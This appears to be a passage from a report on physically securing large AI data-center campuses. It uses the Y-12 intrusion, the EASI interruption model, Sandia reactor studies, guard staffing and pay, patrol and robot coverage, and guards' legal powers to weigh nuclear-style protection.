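On July 28, 2012, three people cut through the fences around a uranium store at Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. They set off several alarms but reached the building and defaced it before any guard saw them in person. The plant was known as one of the most secure places in the United States and planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. *Security Snafu* (Liang, 2012) describes the intruders as an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists, and Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Megan Rice, Greg Boertje-Obed and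 Michael Walli.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reports that the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer posted inside the building, beside where the activists had entered, checked the area with a movable camera, although the rules required a fixed one. The camera showed the activists, who had come through the outermost fence and were cutting the next, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

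The activists cut a third fence, reached the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Officers heard the noise and assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without warning. Plant officials said there was a process for approving such work, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to reach the scene stayed in the patrol vehicle to answer a phone call from a supervisor. The officer told inspectors that the activists went unnoticed until they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered. Even then, the officer did not secure the area and let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor arrived and took control, and a lieutenant ordered a lockdown of the whole protected area.

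Poor maintenance made assessment harder. A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, whereas Pantex, a similar plant in Texas, did. Officers often discovered broken equipment only when they tried to use it.

Sensing also partly failed. One feature of a security device had been broken for an unknown length of time. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that this feature, had it been working, would probably have detected the activists immediately after they entered the alarmed zone. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a signal, not whether all its features worked.

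But other alarms did go off, and officers had several chances to act on them. In May 2012, two months before the break-in, a government assessment had found that Y-12's systems gave a high probability of detection. The inspectors did not dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. Y-12 is strong evidence that a high probability of detection does not ensure that anyone will stop an intruder, even with armed guards close by.

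Managers had come to rely on what the inquiry calls compensatory measures, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm went off near broken equipment. A senior official thought overuse of these measures, together with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. After the government told the site to plan for a smaller security budget, the contractor had also stopped the nightly patrols inside the area and reduced other patrols, which left fewer people to make up for the broken equipment.

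New equipment had added to the problem. Y-12 was installing $85 million of security improvements without hiring more maintenance staff, so workers left repairs undone to install them. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog group POGO, cites another inspector general's report, which found that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without a comprehensive method for managing and integrating its security systems. Responsibility was also split between one contractor that ran the equipment and another that ran the guards. Government officials received a daily list of faults, but neither they nor the contractors worked out what the faults meant when taken together.

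Within 24 hours of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical and began repairing critical equipment. One of the repaired cameras failed again within days. Y-12 later added features to reduce false alarms, began building more barriers and put the guards and the equipment under the same contractor.

A long campus fence will often have failures like this. If each of 80 zones has one camera, and each camera fails once in five years, about 16 will fail every year. About eight zones would be without a working camera at any moment if repairs took six months, but all 80 cameras would be working on most days if repairs took one day.

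## Can responders arrive before the damage is done?

The guards at Y-12 received several alarms and failed to act on them. Even guards who act at once may arrive too late if the intruder has almost finished when the first alarm goes off.

### Delay before and after the first alarm

A barrier gives guards more time to respond only if it stands inside the sensors, because delay before the first alarm doesn't help them. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978), a manual for an early Sandia computer model, gives an example in which an intruder spends two minutes getting through a fence and one minute crossing open ground before coming into view of the first sensor, a camera. Even if those three minutes were extended to thirty, the guards would have no more time to respond.

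The critical detection point is the last place on an intruder's route where an alarm still leaves responders enough time. In *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise about a fictional nuclear site, responders need 146 seconds, and the point lies on the open ground outside the reactor building, where the intruder has 164 seconds of work left. If responders need only 90 seconds, the point moves in to the building's vehicle doors. Adding two minutes of delay at the target moves it further in, to an inner door.

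Faster guards and stronger rooms make more of the indoor sensors useful. With both, the probability of interruption in the exercise is 99%, and adding a sensor to the inner fence leaves it at 99%. This supports critics who argue against relying on the outer fence, but only for a site whose target is small enough to harden.

Fences delay intruders very little. Training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration say that they prevent casual access and can steer intruders, but "are not significant barriers". In the *Path Analysis* exercise, getting through the building's vehicle doors takes six times as long as climbing a fence, and getting through the wall of a vault takes about twenty times as long. The slides also call for balanced delay, meaning that every route to the target should take about the same time, because a very strong door is of little use if the intruder can go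 through a weaker one.

Distance can delay an intruder more than a fence does. Sandia's studies of small reactors assume that attackers run at 3 metres a second. At that speed, they would take about five and a half minutes to cover the 1 km or so from the nearest part of the fence to a building at the centre of a square 1,000-acre campus. If the building were 100 m from the fence, responders would have only 33 seconds. Sensors on the outer boundary are therefore most useful where the important buildings are far from it.

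A vehicle would remove most of this advantage, because at 50 km/h it covers a kilometre in 72 seconds. Vehicle barriers force intruders to continue on foot and make it harder to carry away heavy equipment.

### The EASI model

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced a way of turning these times into a probability. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, and the method was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. For a route with one sensor:

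Probability of interruption = probability of detection × probability of communication × probability that the remaining delay is longer than the response time

The probability of communication is the chance that the alarm reaches the responders. The last term is needed because the guards' response time and the intruder's time to finish both vary. A guard may be at the far end of the site, or an intruder may struggle with a door. EASI treats the two times as independent and normally distributed, so each varies around its average in a bell-shaped curve.

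The difference between two such times also follows a bell curve. If the remaining delay has average D and standard deviation σD, and the response time has average R and standard deviation σR, the difference has average D − R and standard deviation √(σD² + σR²). The chance that the responders arrive first is Φ((D − R) / √(σD² + σR²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. When the two averages are equal, the chance is one half.

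For each sensor, EASI calculates the chance that its alarm is the first to reach the responders. It multiplies this by the chance that responders alerted at that point can still arrive in time, then adds the results for all the sensors. A sensor on the last door may add almost nothing to the total, even if it is almost certain to raise an alarm, because responders would have so little time left to arrive.

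Analysts calculate system effectiveness by multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization. Sandia National Laboratories calculates risk as the chance that the system fails multiplied by the consequence of a successful attack. In its example, with the consequence rated 0.9 on a scale up to 1, cutting the acceptable risk from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the required effectiveness from 78% to 94%.

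### A worked case

In this hypothetical case, a sensor detects 90% of intruders, and 95% of its alarms reach the responders. After the alarm, an intruder needs an average of 280 more seconds to finish doing the damage. On-site guards take an average of 270 seconds to arrive, and the police take 900. Each time has a standard deviation of 30% of its average.

On average, the guards arrive only 10 seconds before the damage is done, with a standard deviation of 117 seconds. When an alarm reaches them, they arrive in time in 53% of cases, so the probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.53, or about 46%. The table shows how this probability changes.

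| Responders and change | Remaining delay (s) | Response time (s) | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on site | 280 | 270 | 46% |
| Guards on site, assessment takes 30 s longer | 280 | 300 | 37% |
| Guards on site, detection raised to 99% | 280 | 270 | 50% |
| Guards on site, response time halved | 280 | 135 | 80% |
| Guards on site, 300 s more delay at the building | 580 | 270 | 81% |
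| Police | 280 | 900 | 1% |
| Police, 300 s more delay at the building | 580 | 900 | 14% |

A much better sensor raises the chance that responders arrive in time by only four percentage points, because detection was not the main problem. Halving the response time, or doubling the delay by adding 300 seconds, raises it by about 35 points. If those 300 seconds came before the first sensor, the chance would stay at 46%. If an operator hesitates over the alarm for 30 seconds, the chance falls by more than the four points gained from the better sensor.

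Extra delay cannot raise the result above 86%, the chance that an alarm occurs and reaches the responders. If the guards also win nine out of ten confrontations, the system stops 41% of attempts in the original case and 73% with the stronger building.

In Sasser's 1978 example, a site has three sensors, and responders who need four minutes to arrive interrupt 35% of attempts. Raising the camera's probability of detection from 30% to 80% increases this to 75%, but cutting the response time to three minutes increases it to about 88%. A barrier in an inner hallway that delays intruders by one and a half to two minutes brings it close to 90%. The owner of such a site should therefore find out what a faster response and a hallway barrier would cost before buying a better camera.

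### How long the police take

The police in the worked case arrive before the damage is done in only about one in seventy detected attempts. Their 15-minute response time is assumed, as are the response times in Sandia's studies. In *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility* (2020), Cipiti, Parks and colleagues assumed that two local officers would reach a hypothetical fuel reprocessing plant in ten minutes. Other Sandia studies have assumed that a full team from outside would take 30 or 60 minutes.

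The national average police response time is a poor substitute for local measurements, because a campus on former farmland may share a few patrol cars with a whole county. A car 20 km away that averages 80 km/h needs 15 minutes for the drive alone. The owner can ask the local dispatcher for response times for past urgent calls near the site, including the slowest and those at night.

Even these records may understate response times. They usually show when the first car reached the address, whereas the response time in EASI runs until enough officers are in place to confront the intruder. At Hyperion's planned size, even a straight drive from the centre to a corner would take almost four minutes at 40 km/h. Officers may also have to wait for an escort, or for colleagues if the intruders are armed.

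Suppose the remaining delay and the response time each have a standard deviation equal to 30% of their average. By the formula, responders then have a 90% chance of arriving first only if the average remaining delay is at least about 1.8 times the average response time.

| Average response time | Remaining delay needed for a 90% chance of arriving first |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 18 minutes |
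| 15 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 54 minutes |

An ordinary fence and a locked door will not delay a prepared saboteur for 27 minutes. Relying on the police makes more sense against trespassers, who may leave as soon as someone challenges them, and against thieves, who still have to get away. The theft route in the *Path Analysis* exercise includes 140 seconds for leaving the site.

### Off-site response in Sandia's reactor studies

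Some developers of small reactors have hoped to rely on outside responders instead of keeping an armed force on site. The owner of an AI campus faces the same choice. Sandia has tested the idea on hypothetical plants.

In *U.S. Domestic Pebble Bed Reactor*, Evans, Horowitz and colleagues (2021) designed a plant with no armed responders of its own. In their scenario, four to eight attackers with military training try to sabotage a reactor or a container of spent fuel. In the first design, the attackers need between 578 and 1,073 seconds to succeed, depending on the target, while the responders need 1,800 seconds to arrive. The sensors detect 99% of attacks, but the probability of interruption is zero for all seven targets because the responders arrive too late.

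The designers then strengthened the plant in steps. They first added fog and slippery liquids to the stairwells, which delayed the attackers by only 25 to 35 seconds. In Sandia's exercises, the two together multiplied the time needed to get through a barrier by about 2.5, so they add little delay where the barrier is weak. In the sixth step, the designers put thicker walls around the reactors, which added about 1,830 seconds, or half an hour. After eight steps, every target took at least 2,363 seconds to sabotage, and the probability of interruption was 99%.

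Preparing for a 60-minute response took three more steps. The first added corridors with fog and slippery liquids, but the corridors gave the attackers a quicker way in and cut the time to reach a reactor from about 3,000 seconds to 2,200. Stronger doors and walls later raised the time for every target above 3,600 seconds.

At one target, intruders would need only 83 seconds more than the 60-minute response time, yet the reported probability of interruption is 99%. That probability is reasonable only if both times are almost certain. If each had a standard deviation of 30%, as in the worked case, the responders would arrive first only about 52% of the time. A design with such a small margin needs far better evidence for its times than a computer model can provide.

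Arriving early was not enough, because responders also had to defeat the attackers. The table shows how many times they won in 100 simulated attacks on the strengthened reactor plant.

| Response | 4 attackers | 6 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight responders after 30 minutes | 75 | 42 | 6 |
| The same, with guards already posted in the reactor buildings | 100 | 97 | 78 |
| Eight responders after 30 minutes, with mobile protection and another way in | 100 | 100 | 99 |
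| Eight responders after 60 minutes | 52 | 26 | 4 |
| The same, with guards already posted in the reactor buildings | 99 | 99 | 85 |
| Eight responders after 60 minutes, with mobile protection and another way in | 100 | 86 | 53 |

In the basic 30-minute case, a system with a 99% probability of interruption stopped only about 6% of attacks by eight attackers. The attackers had used the half hour to take up strong positions inside the building, where the walls that delay attackers can later protect them from responders.

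Posting a few guards inside made a great difference, though part of the improvement came from having twelve defenders instead of eight. The last column shows 85 wins after 60 minutes and 78 after 30, but with 100 simulations that difference could be chance. The third strategy shows that planning and equipment can matter as much as the number of defenders, but it requires a second protected way into the building.

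### Responders already on site

Evans and McCullough (2025), in *Security-by-Design*, compared off-site and on-site forces at a hypothetical light-water reactor. For the off-site force, an earlier Sandia team had added concrete, doors and other barriers to delay attackers for about 43 to 92 minutes. Responders who needed 30 minutes to respond had a 99% to 100% chance of interrupting the attack. In one set of simulations, eight responders defeated every attack by four or five people and 85 of 100 attacks by eight people.

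Evans and McCullough then redesigned the plant around guards already on site. They moved offices out of the protected area to give the guards a clear view, and put the most important equipment below ground. In a two-day exercise with a computer model and security experts, the guards in the first layout stopped five attackers but lost to eight. A second layout gave them more protected positions, some facing the inside of the building, and they stopped all eight without losing a guard.

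They conclude that an on-site force is better for both security and cost, mainly because the off-site plan needs more barriers and, by their estimate, more staff in total. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The off-site results came from repeated simulations of whole attacks, while the on-site results came from playing through a few attacks and simulating each fight 100 times. The experts also changed the attackers' approach between the two eight-person tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new layout.

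The planning burden of an off-site force is easier to judge. Evans and McCullough quote draft guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which a plant that relied on police should consider agreements with at least two separate agencies. Each would have to be able to defeat the design basis threat (DBT) by itself. Private responders would wait in at least two places away from the plant, and the off-site force would hold quarterly drills and an annual force-on-force exercise. The owner might also have to pay police officers to stay available so that another emergency did not call them away.

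The same standard would be very hard to meet for an AI campus that relied on the police. Joint exercises and a shared radio plan are useful, but they do not enable a small police department to defeat eight trained attackers. The police need that ability only if the owner has chosen a DBT that goes beyond thieves and protesters, in which case the owner needs to know whether they have it.

In *U.S. Domestic Molten Salt Reactor*, Evans, Stromberg and colleagues (2023) tested a small on-site force against four to eight attackers in three scenarios. They estimated that the force had a 92% to 99% chance of neutralizing the attackers. In the hardest case, two guards lost the first exchange with eight attackers in 936 of 1,000 simulations. In 924 of 1,000 simulations of the next exchange, a second pair inside the building beat the six attackers assumed to remain. The high overall probability therefore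 depends on having a second line of defense and on the assumption that it starts from a favorable position.

Cipiti and colleagues found that a site with its own guards and a high probability of interruption could still be poorly protected against some attacks. The plant they studied had ten on-site responders and a 99% probability of interruption in every scenario. The guards prevented at least 75% of thefts by up to six outsiders, mostly by surrounding the building and waiting for the thieves to come out. The system did much worse against sabotage and against thieves with an insider's help. Better barriers, a different guard layout and earlier detection eventually raised its effectiveness to at least 90% in all scenarios.

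These studies mostly support the claim by advocates of nuclear-style protection that an outside force rarely makes up for the time it loses. They also support critics of relying on the outer fence, because thick walls near the target provided most of the extra delay. Sandia's list of best practices covers both points, with barriers placed after detection and a response force inside the perimeter. But all the sites and attackers in the studies are hypothetical. Sandia designed these plants to compare security arrangements, so the percentages are not forecasts for a real reactor, let alone an AI campus.

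### What the model leaves out

EASI's results are only as accurate as the times an analyst enters. In the worked case, the probability of interruption is 58% if the guards need 230 seconds instead of 270, and 35% if they need 310. An analyst can easily misjudge the response time by 40 seconds on a site several kilometres across.

Delay times are harder to measure than response times because analysts cannot test every wall of a finished building by breaking through it. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's slides, analysts use manufacturers' data, expert opinion and timed tests of barriers, and adjust them for the tools the attacker is assumed to have in the design basis threat (DBT). Wyss and Hendrickson, two Sandia researchers, criticise the usual practice of adding up the times for separate tasks while largely ignoring uncertainty and the effects of stress and fatigue.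 They also say analysts often cut the times to an unrealistic worst case. These short estimates protect against overconfidence, but they can lead an owner to pay for barriers the site does not need.

The result also depends on how much the times are assumed to vary. In the *Path Analysis* exercise, the standard deviation of each task is about 30% of its average time. For a single 280-second task, that is 84 seconds. If the same delay consists of four equal and independent tasks, their errors partly cancel and the standard deviation of the total is 42 seconds. The errors do not cancel if an analyst has overestimated how long every barrier will delay the attacker. A bell curve also fits police response times poorly, because an officer who is busy with another emergency may arrive an hour late but can't arrive an hour early.

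EASI examines one route at a time and, according to Sasser, does not identify which route to examine. A fence with 80 zones around a campus with eight data halls gives 640 combinations of zone and hall, not counting separate doors. PathTrace, a newer program from Sandia National Laboratories, searches for the quickest route, the route with the least chance of detection, and the route on which the defenders do worst. Evans and colleagues used it in the pebble-bed study and found the quicker way in that the new corridors had created. PathTrace can search only the routes and actions included in the model.

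The basic calculation also leaves out surprise and deception. It assumes that the guards recognise that the alarm is genuine, know where to go and can leave their other duties. It also assumes that the two times are independent, but an attacker who misleads the guards, or an insider who helps the attacker, may change both at once.

Multiplying the probability of interruption by the probability of neutralization also assumes that the two are independent. In the pebble-bed simulations, however, neutralization depended on response time. With four attackers, the responders' wins fell from 75 to 52 when they arrived after 60 minutes instead of 30. An analyst should therefore re-estimate the probability of neutralization whenever the response time changes.

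Drills can replace some guesses with measurements. If response times have a standard deviation of 81 seconds, as they do for the guards in the worked case, twenty timed drills would give the average to within about 40 seconds. The owner would need to run the drills without warning, at different hours and to different buildings, and stop the clock only when enough guards had arrived.

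## How many guards and patrols does full coverage take?

Timed drills measure how quickly guards respond when they are already on duty and free to move. Keeping guards available at every hour of the year takes far more people than there are posts.

### Five people for each post

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training raise that number. If an employer pays each guard for 2,080 hours a year and these absences take up 330 of them, 1,750 hours remain. Filling one post for the year's 8,760 hours then takes five people, and filling ten posts takes 50.

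Evans and McCullough allow only four people per post in their staffing estimates for a hypothetical small reactor, where guards work rotating 12-hour shifts. Four people can fill a post only if each works 42 hours a week and nobody takes leave. The table shows the posts in their estimates for both kinds of response force, with the staff needed at four and at five people per post.

| Post | On-site force | Off-site force |
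|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Field supervisors and response team leads | 2 | 2 |
| Alarm station operators | 2 | 2 |
| Armed responders | 4 | 10 |
| Other armed officers | 3 | 4 |
| Total posts | 12 | 19 |
| Staff at four per post | 48 | 76 |
| Staff at five per post | 60 | 95 |

The on-site plan has four armed responders, but current nuclear rules require at least ten. A US power reactor could adopt the plan only with an exemption or a rule change.

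Guards could in principle watch a whole fence without sensors. Keeping one guard in each of the 80 zones of an 8 km fence would take 400 guards, about twice the permanent workforce of a typical data center. Hyperion's fence, estimated at 14.4 km, would take 720.

If sensors and cameras monitor the fence, the number of guards depends much less on its length. A hypothetical 1,000-acre campus might have one supervisor, two alarm operators, four guards at the gates and two in patrol vehicles. Staffing those nine posts takes 45 people, or five per post. Ten armed responders would bring the total to 19 posts and 95 people.

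Construction adds work at the gates. If 5,000 workers arrive over two hours and each check takes ten seconds, the site needs seven open lanes. Those guards work only at busy times, so the rule of five people per post does not apply to them.

### The payroll for ten posts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the mean pay of US security guards at $20.42 an hour, or $42,470 a year, and the median at $18.28 an hour. These figures are for May 2025 and do not separate armed from unarmed guards. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, the best-paid tenth earn at least $28.29 an hour.

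Minimum rates for federal contracts come closer to showing the difference. For two parishes in central Louisiana, the Department of Labor's *Register of Wage Determinations Under the Service Contract Act* (2026) gives $17.35 an hour for a Guard I and $19.40 for a Guard II, the grade normally used for guards trained with firearms. Contractors must also provide benefits, which rose to $5.92 an hour in August 2026, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A private campus is not bound by these rates, but they are a reasonable guide to the lower end of the market.

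The table applies each rate to 50 people paid for 2,080 hours a year. It includes police patrol officers' pay because a site that wants guards who can fight a trained team would have to compete with police forces for some recruits.

| Basis for pay | Hourly wage | Wages for ten posts | Wages and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard I, central Louisiana | $17.35 | $1.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Guard II, central Louisiana | $19.40 | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
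| US guards, mean | $20.42 | $2.1 million | $2.7 million |
| US guards, 90th percentile | $28.29 | $2.9 million | $3.6 million |
| US police patrol officers, mean | $38.08 | $4.0 million | $4.6 million |

These totals exclude overtime, payroll taxes, training, vehicles, weapons and a contractor's profit. The 12% rise in the Louisiana minimum for a Guard II is not a reliable estimate of how much more an effective armed force costs than an unarmed one. At police pay, ten posts cost nearly as much as the $5 million guard force compared earlier with expected losses.

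Even $4.6 million a year is only about 0.015% of the $31.2 billion capital cost estimated for the Abilene campus. The owner of such a campus could almost certainly afford the guards, but may still decide that they would prevent too little loss to be worth the money.

### What a patrol sees

A vehicle that circles an 8 km fence at 20 km/h passes each point every 24 minutes. Suppose an intruder spends 60 seconds at the fence, and a guard in the vehicle can see the intruder from anywhere along a 200 m stretch, which takes 36 seconds to drive. The guard sees the intruder only if the vehicle enters the stretch between 36 seconds before the intruder arrives and the moment the intruder leaves. That window lasts 96 seconds, or 6.7% of each lap.

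For n vehicles spaced evenly around the fence, the general formula is:

Chance of seeing the intruder = n × (speed × time at the fence + length of the visible stretch) / length of the fence

The result cannot exceed 1, and it assumes that the guard notices anyone in view. The table varies the example.

| Patrol and intruder | Chance of seeing the intruder |
|---|---|
| One vehicle, 8 km fence, 60 seconds | 7% |
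| One vehicle, 14.4 km fence, 60 seconds | 4% |
| Two vehicles, 8 km fence, 60 seconds | 13% |
| Five vehicles, 8 km fence, 60 seconds | 33% |
| One vehicle, 8 km fence, 10 minutes | 44% |

Patrols would need 15 vehicles and 75 drivers to pass every intruder in time. They do much better against someone who stays in view for ten minutes, such as a thief loading cable into a truck.

Where sensors work, a patrol adds very little detection. If a sensor picks up 90% of intruders and a patrol independently sees 7%, together they detect 90.7%. The patrol is more valuable when a sensor or camera is out of service. It may also find a hole in the fence, on average about 12 minutes after the intruder has gone through. That is too late to stop quick sabotage but early enough to start a search.

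Guards on patrol also check alarms, though good cameras make most of these visits unnecessary. If the fence produces 80 nuisance alarms a day and each visit takes ten minutes, visiting them all takes more than 13 hours, over half the time of one post staffed around the clock.

An owner with only one vehicle may do better to keep it near the centre of the campus and send it out for irregular patrols, which still deter trespassers, than to have it patrol continuously. On an 8 km perimeter road, a single patrol vehicle is on average 2 km from an alarm, or three minutes at 40 km/h. A vehicle waiting at the centre of a square campus is on average about 1.2 km from an alarm at the fence and could arrive in less than two minutes if the roads were direct. Two patrol vehicles on opposite sides of the perimeter would average one and a half minutes.

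### Guard numbers at nuclear plants

Security forces make up nearly 20% of the workforce at several US nuclear plants, according to *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (Yadav, Christian and colleagues, 2022). At a plant with 700 employees, that would be about 140 people, enough for 28 posts. The federal minimum of ten armed responders fills only ten of those posts. Other guards keep watch from fixed positions, patrol on foot or in vehicles, and stand in for equipment that is not working.

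Yadav and colleagues estimate that protecting a plant accounts for about 7% of the total cost of generating its power, and that labor is half of that. The same force would be a much smaller share of the cost of an AI campus. At police pay with benefits, 140 guards would cost $12.8 million a year. If the Abilene campus depreciates evenly over five years, it loses $6.2 billion in value a year, and the guards would add 0.2% to that.

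The number of guards depends more on the number of targets and the strength of the expected attacker than on the amount of land. Idaho National Laboratory's *Director of Safeguards and Security*, an undated job advert, mentions a protective force of more than 250. The laboratory's desert site covers about 890 square miles, nearly 180 times the area planned for Hyperion. At the same ratio of guards to land, Hyperion would have only one or two guards, which would be far too few.

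A site can sometimes use fewer guards if it can recover better from an attack. Yadav and colleagues simulated attacks on a hypothetical reactor whose operators could connect portable pumps and generators after saboteurs had damaged the permanent ones. Across four scenarios that went beyond the design basis threat (DBT), this equipment cut the combined chance of core damage from 63% to 26%. In a separate exercise, they removed the least effective guard posts one at a time. The attackers' chance of success stayed below its starting level until they removed the fifth post, which raised it above that level.

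Four fewer posts means about 20 fewer jobs. The result comes from a model of one hypothetical plant and assumes that operators can work safely after the attack. Still, it suggests that an owner who can replace damaged cooling equipment in days may need fewer guards around it than one who would wait a year.

### Robots, drones and remote monitoring

Novva, a data-center company in Utah, was using four-legged robots on its campus in the early 2020s. A robot can carry a thermal camera, repeat the same route without boredom and record each patrol.

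It is also slow, taking 89 minutes to go round an 8 km fence at a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second. By the same formula as for vehicles, a robot would have a less than 4% chance of seeing the intruder who spends 60 seconds at the fence, so matching one vehicle would take nearly two robots. Robots make more sense inside a compound of transformers or cooling equipment, where distances are short and a camera may also spot an overheating part.

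A robot maker's count of hours patrolled or incidents found is weak evidence of security, because it does not show how many intruders the robot missed. Trials by customers are more useful. New York's police began a trial of a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and ended it after several months. Officers accompanied the robot on its rounds. A crowded station is very different from a fence, but the trial illustrates how a low hourly rental price can hide the cost of staff, since a robot that needs an escort does not save a guard post.

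A guard post costs about $274,000 a year at mean pay with benefits, so a robot that replaced one could be expensive and still save money. Supervising and repairing the robot would reduce the savings, and there would be none if the guard still had to stay on site to respond to alarms.

Drones are better suited to checking alarms than to continuous patrols. On a square 1,000-acre campus, a drone that launches from the centre in 30 seconds and flies at 15 metres a second reaches the fence in about one and a half to two minutes. A vehicle on a direct road would be at least as fast, but few roads are direct, and the drone shows the control room what is there without putting a guard in danger. It could also spare guards many trips to nuisance alarms.

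High wind, ice and heavy rain can ground a drone when outdoor sensors raise the most nuisance alarms. Federal aviation rules normally require the pilot or an observer to keep a small drone in sight, so flying one from a distant control room needs further permission. Neither a drone nor a robot can detain anyone, so the probability of neutralization still depends on people.

Remote monitoring can save more posts than either machine. If each of ten campuses has two alarm operators on duty, the owner employs 100 people to fill those seats. A shared center with six seats would need 30. Six operators could easily handle an ordinary day, when each campus has 80 alarms that take 30 seconds each, or 40 minutes of work. But the center would need enough staff for storms that set off sensors at several campuses at once, and a broken connection could leave a campus with no one assessing its alarms.

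Evans and colleagues chose a compromise for their hypothetical reactor near Portland, with a two-operator alarm station on site and a backup station in the owner's engineering office elsewhere. An AI campus could do the same, or it could put the main station off site and keep a small backup station on site.

### What private guards may do

Private guards in the United States work mainly under state law, and in most states they have roughly the same power of arrest as any other private person. They can usually hold someone who commits a crime in front of them until the police arrive, but the details differ between states. A guard who detains the wrong person or uses too much force may face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

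Guards may use reasonable force to defend themselves and others. States generally allow deadly force only against threats of death or serious injury, not to protect equipment alone. Texas, however, permits it to protect property in a few narrow cases, such as stopping an arson when nothing less would work. Many states also require a separate license for armed guards, and federal law bars private security companies from possessing newly made machine guns.

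North Carolina allows private employers to set up company police agencies whose officers can make arrests on company property, and Virginia courts can appoint private guards as special conservators of the peace. An owner can also hire off-duty police officers if the local department permits it.

Guards at commercial nuclear plants are private employees too. In May 2025, TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, asked state legislators to give its guards legal protection. *TerraPower Plant Will Have More Nuclear Cops Than The Local Sheriff's Office* (Madison, 2025) reports the testimony of the company's security manager, Melissa Darlington. She said federal rules require a plant's defense to include the possible use of lethal force, but federal law does not protect guards who use it from prosecution or lawsuits. By her count, nine of the 28 states with commercial plants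 have laws to protect them.

The draft Wyoming bill would have protected guards and their employers when the guards acted on a reasonable belief and within their duties. It would also have let guards detain people for crimes including trespass, arson, theft and radiological sabotage while they called the police. State senator Chris Rothfuss objected that civilians do not normally get the right to use lethal force on behalf of a corporation. He also worried that guards might use their powers on the other side of town, and legislators discussed limiting those powers to the plant.

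Darlington told them that no operating commercial plant used deputized police officers. TerraPower had also made its protected area smaller to keep its guards close to the reactor. A smaller protected area would suit an AI campus too, because it limits the number of posts and the area where a company's armed guards may confront people.

Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorize guards at certain sites to carry weapons, including machine guns, that other laws would forbid. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* lists the regulated entities that may apply. Having valuable computers does not alone make a data center eligible. The same act lets guards at government nuclear weapons sites such as Y-12 make arrests under federal authority, even when they work for a contractor.

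These differences weaken the case for copying a nuclear guard force. Guards facing an armed team could lawfully defend themselves almost anywhere. But the law might allow guards at an AI campus to use only limited force against an unarmed saboteur who was about to wreck a transformer and threatened nobody. The owner should settle the guards' powers with state authorities before estimating how often guards would stop an attack, and rely on barriers where the law would make guards hesitate.

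A large private guard force does not reduce the load on local police either. TerraPower's guards will outnumber the law enforcement officers in Lincoln County, which covers 4,000 square miles, but the sheriff still expects to need more officers and more help from neighbouring departments.

### Turnover and attention

Security guards earn much less than people in comparable jobs. Airport security screeners, who also spend their shifts looking for rare threats, earn a mean of $30.92 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is 51% more than guards earn, and police patrol officers earn 86% more than guards. A campus that pays ordinary guard wages is likely to lose some of its best guards.

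If half of a 50-person force leaves each year, the site has to train a new guard about every two weeks. At six weeks each, training takes up 150 weeks of work a year, the equivalent of nearly three full-time jobs. If ten of the 50 jobs are vacant, the other 40 guards each have to spend a quarter more time on post.

Higher pay may not be enough if several employers want the same experienced people. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) describes problems recruiting and keeping nuclear security staff. It also predicts that modernizing nuclear weapons will increase the need for security personnel at Air Force bases, and that small reactors will increase demand for people with technical skills. AI campuses that want a nuclear-style force would add to that demand.

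Experience matters because people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A guard at a screen has a harder task, because the shift may last 12 hours and a real intrusion may not come for months. In the earlier example of one intrusion a month, five people who share one seat will each see a real alarm about once every five and a half months.

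The operator's task is easier when software shows only alarms instead of dozens of live pictures. Supervisors can also insert one realistic test alarm into every shift to measure how often operators judge correctly. With two 12-hour shifts a day, each of the five operators gets about 12 tests a month.

Changing tasks every half hour may help operators stay alert, but it requires a second trained person. According to the training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration, an alarm station operator also monitors the door controls, cameras and barriers, and talks to the responders during an emergency. Without a second person, one operator would have to do all of this while new alarms were still arriving.

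Long shifts mean fewer handovers and more days off, but they leave guards tired. Guards at nuclear plants normally may not work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period or 72 hours in any seven days. Federal law sets no such limit for guards at AI campuses, so an owner who wants one would have to write it into the guard contract.

In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed alternative limits on working hours for periods when staff have to stay at the plant. The limits on ordinary working weeks would remain, but plants would stop sending the NRC annual reports on fatigue, making it harder for the NRC to notice a plant that relied heavily on overtime. The proposal would also lower the rate of random drug testing for most employees, but not for those with critical safety or security duties.

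## Do the methods of nuclear plants, refineries and chip fabs fit an AI campus?

Nuclear plants' method of analysis, legal regime and level of protection are separate, and an AI campus may need one without the others. A campus can adopt a single nuclear practice, such as limits on guards' working hours, without coming under nuclear law. Its owner could also choose what to protect in the way nuclear designers do, without hiring as many guards as a nuclear plant.

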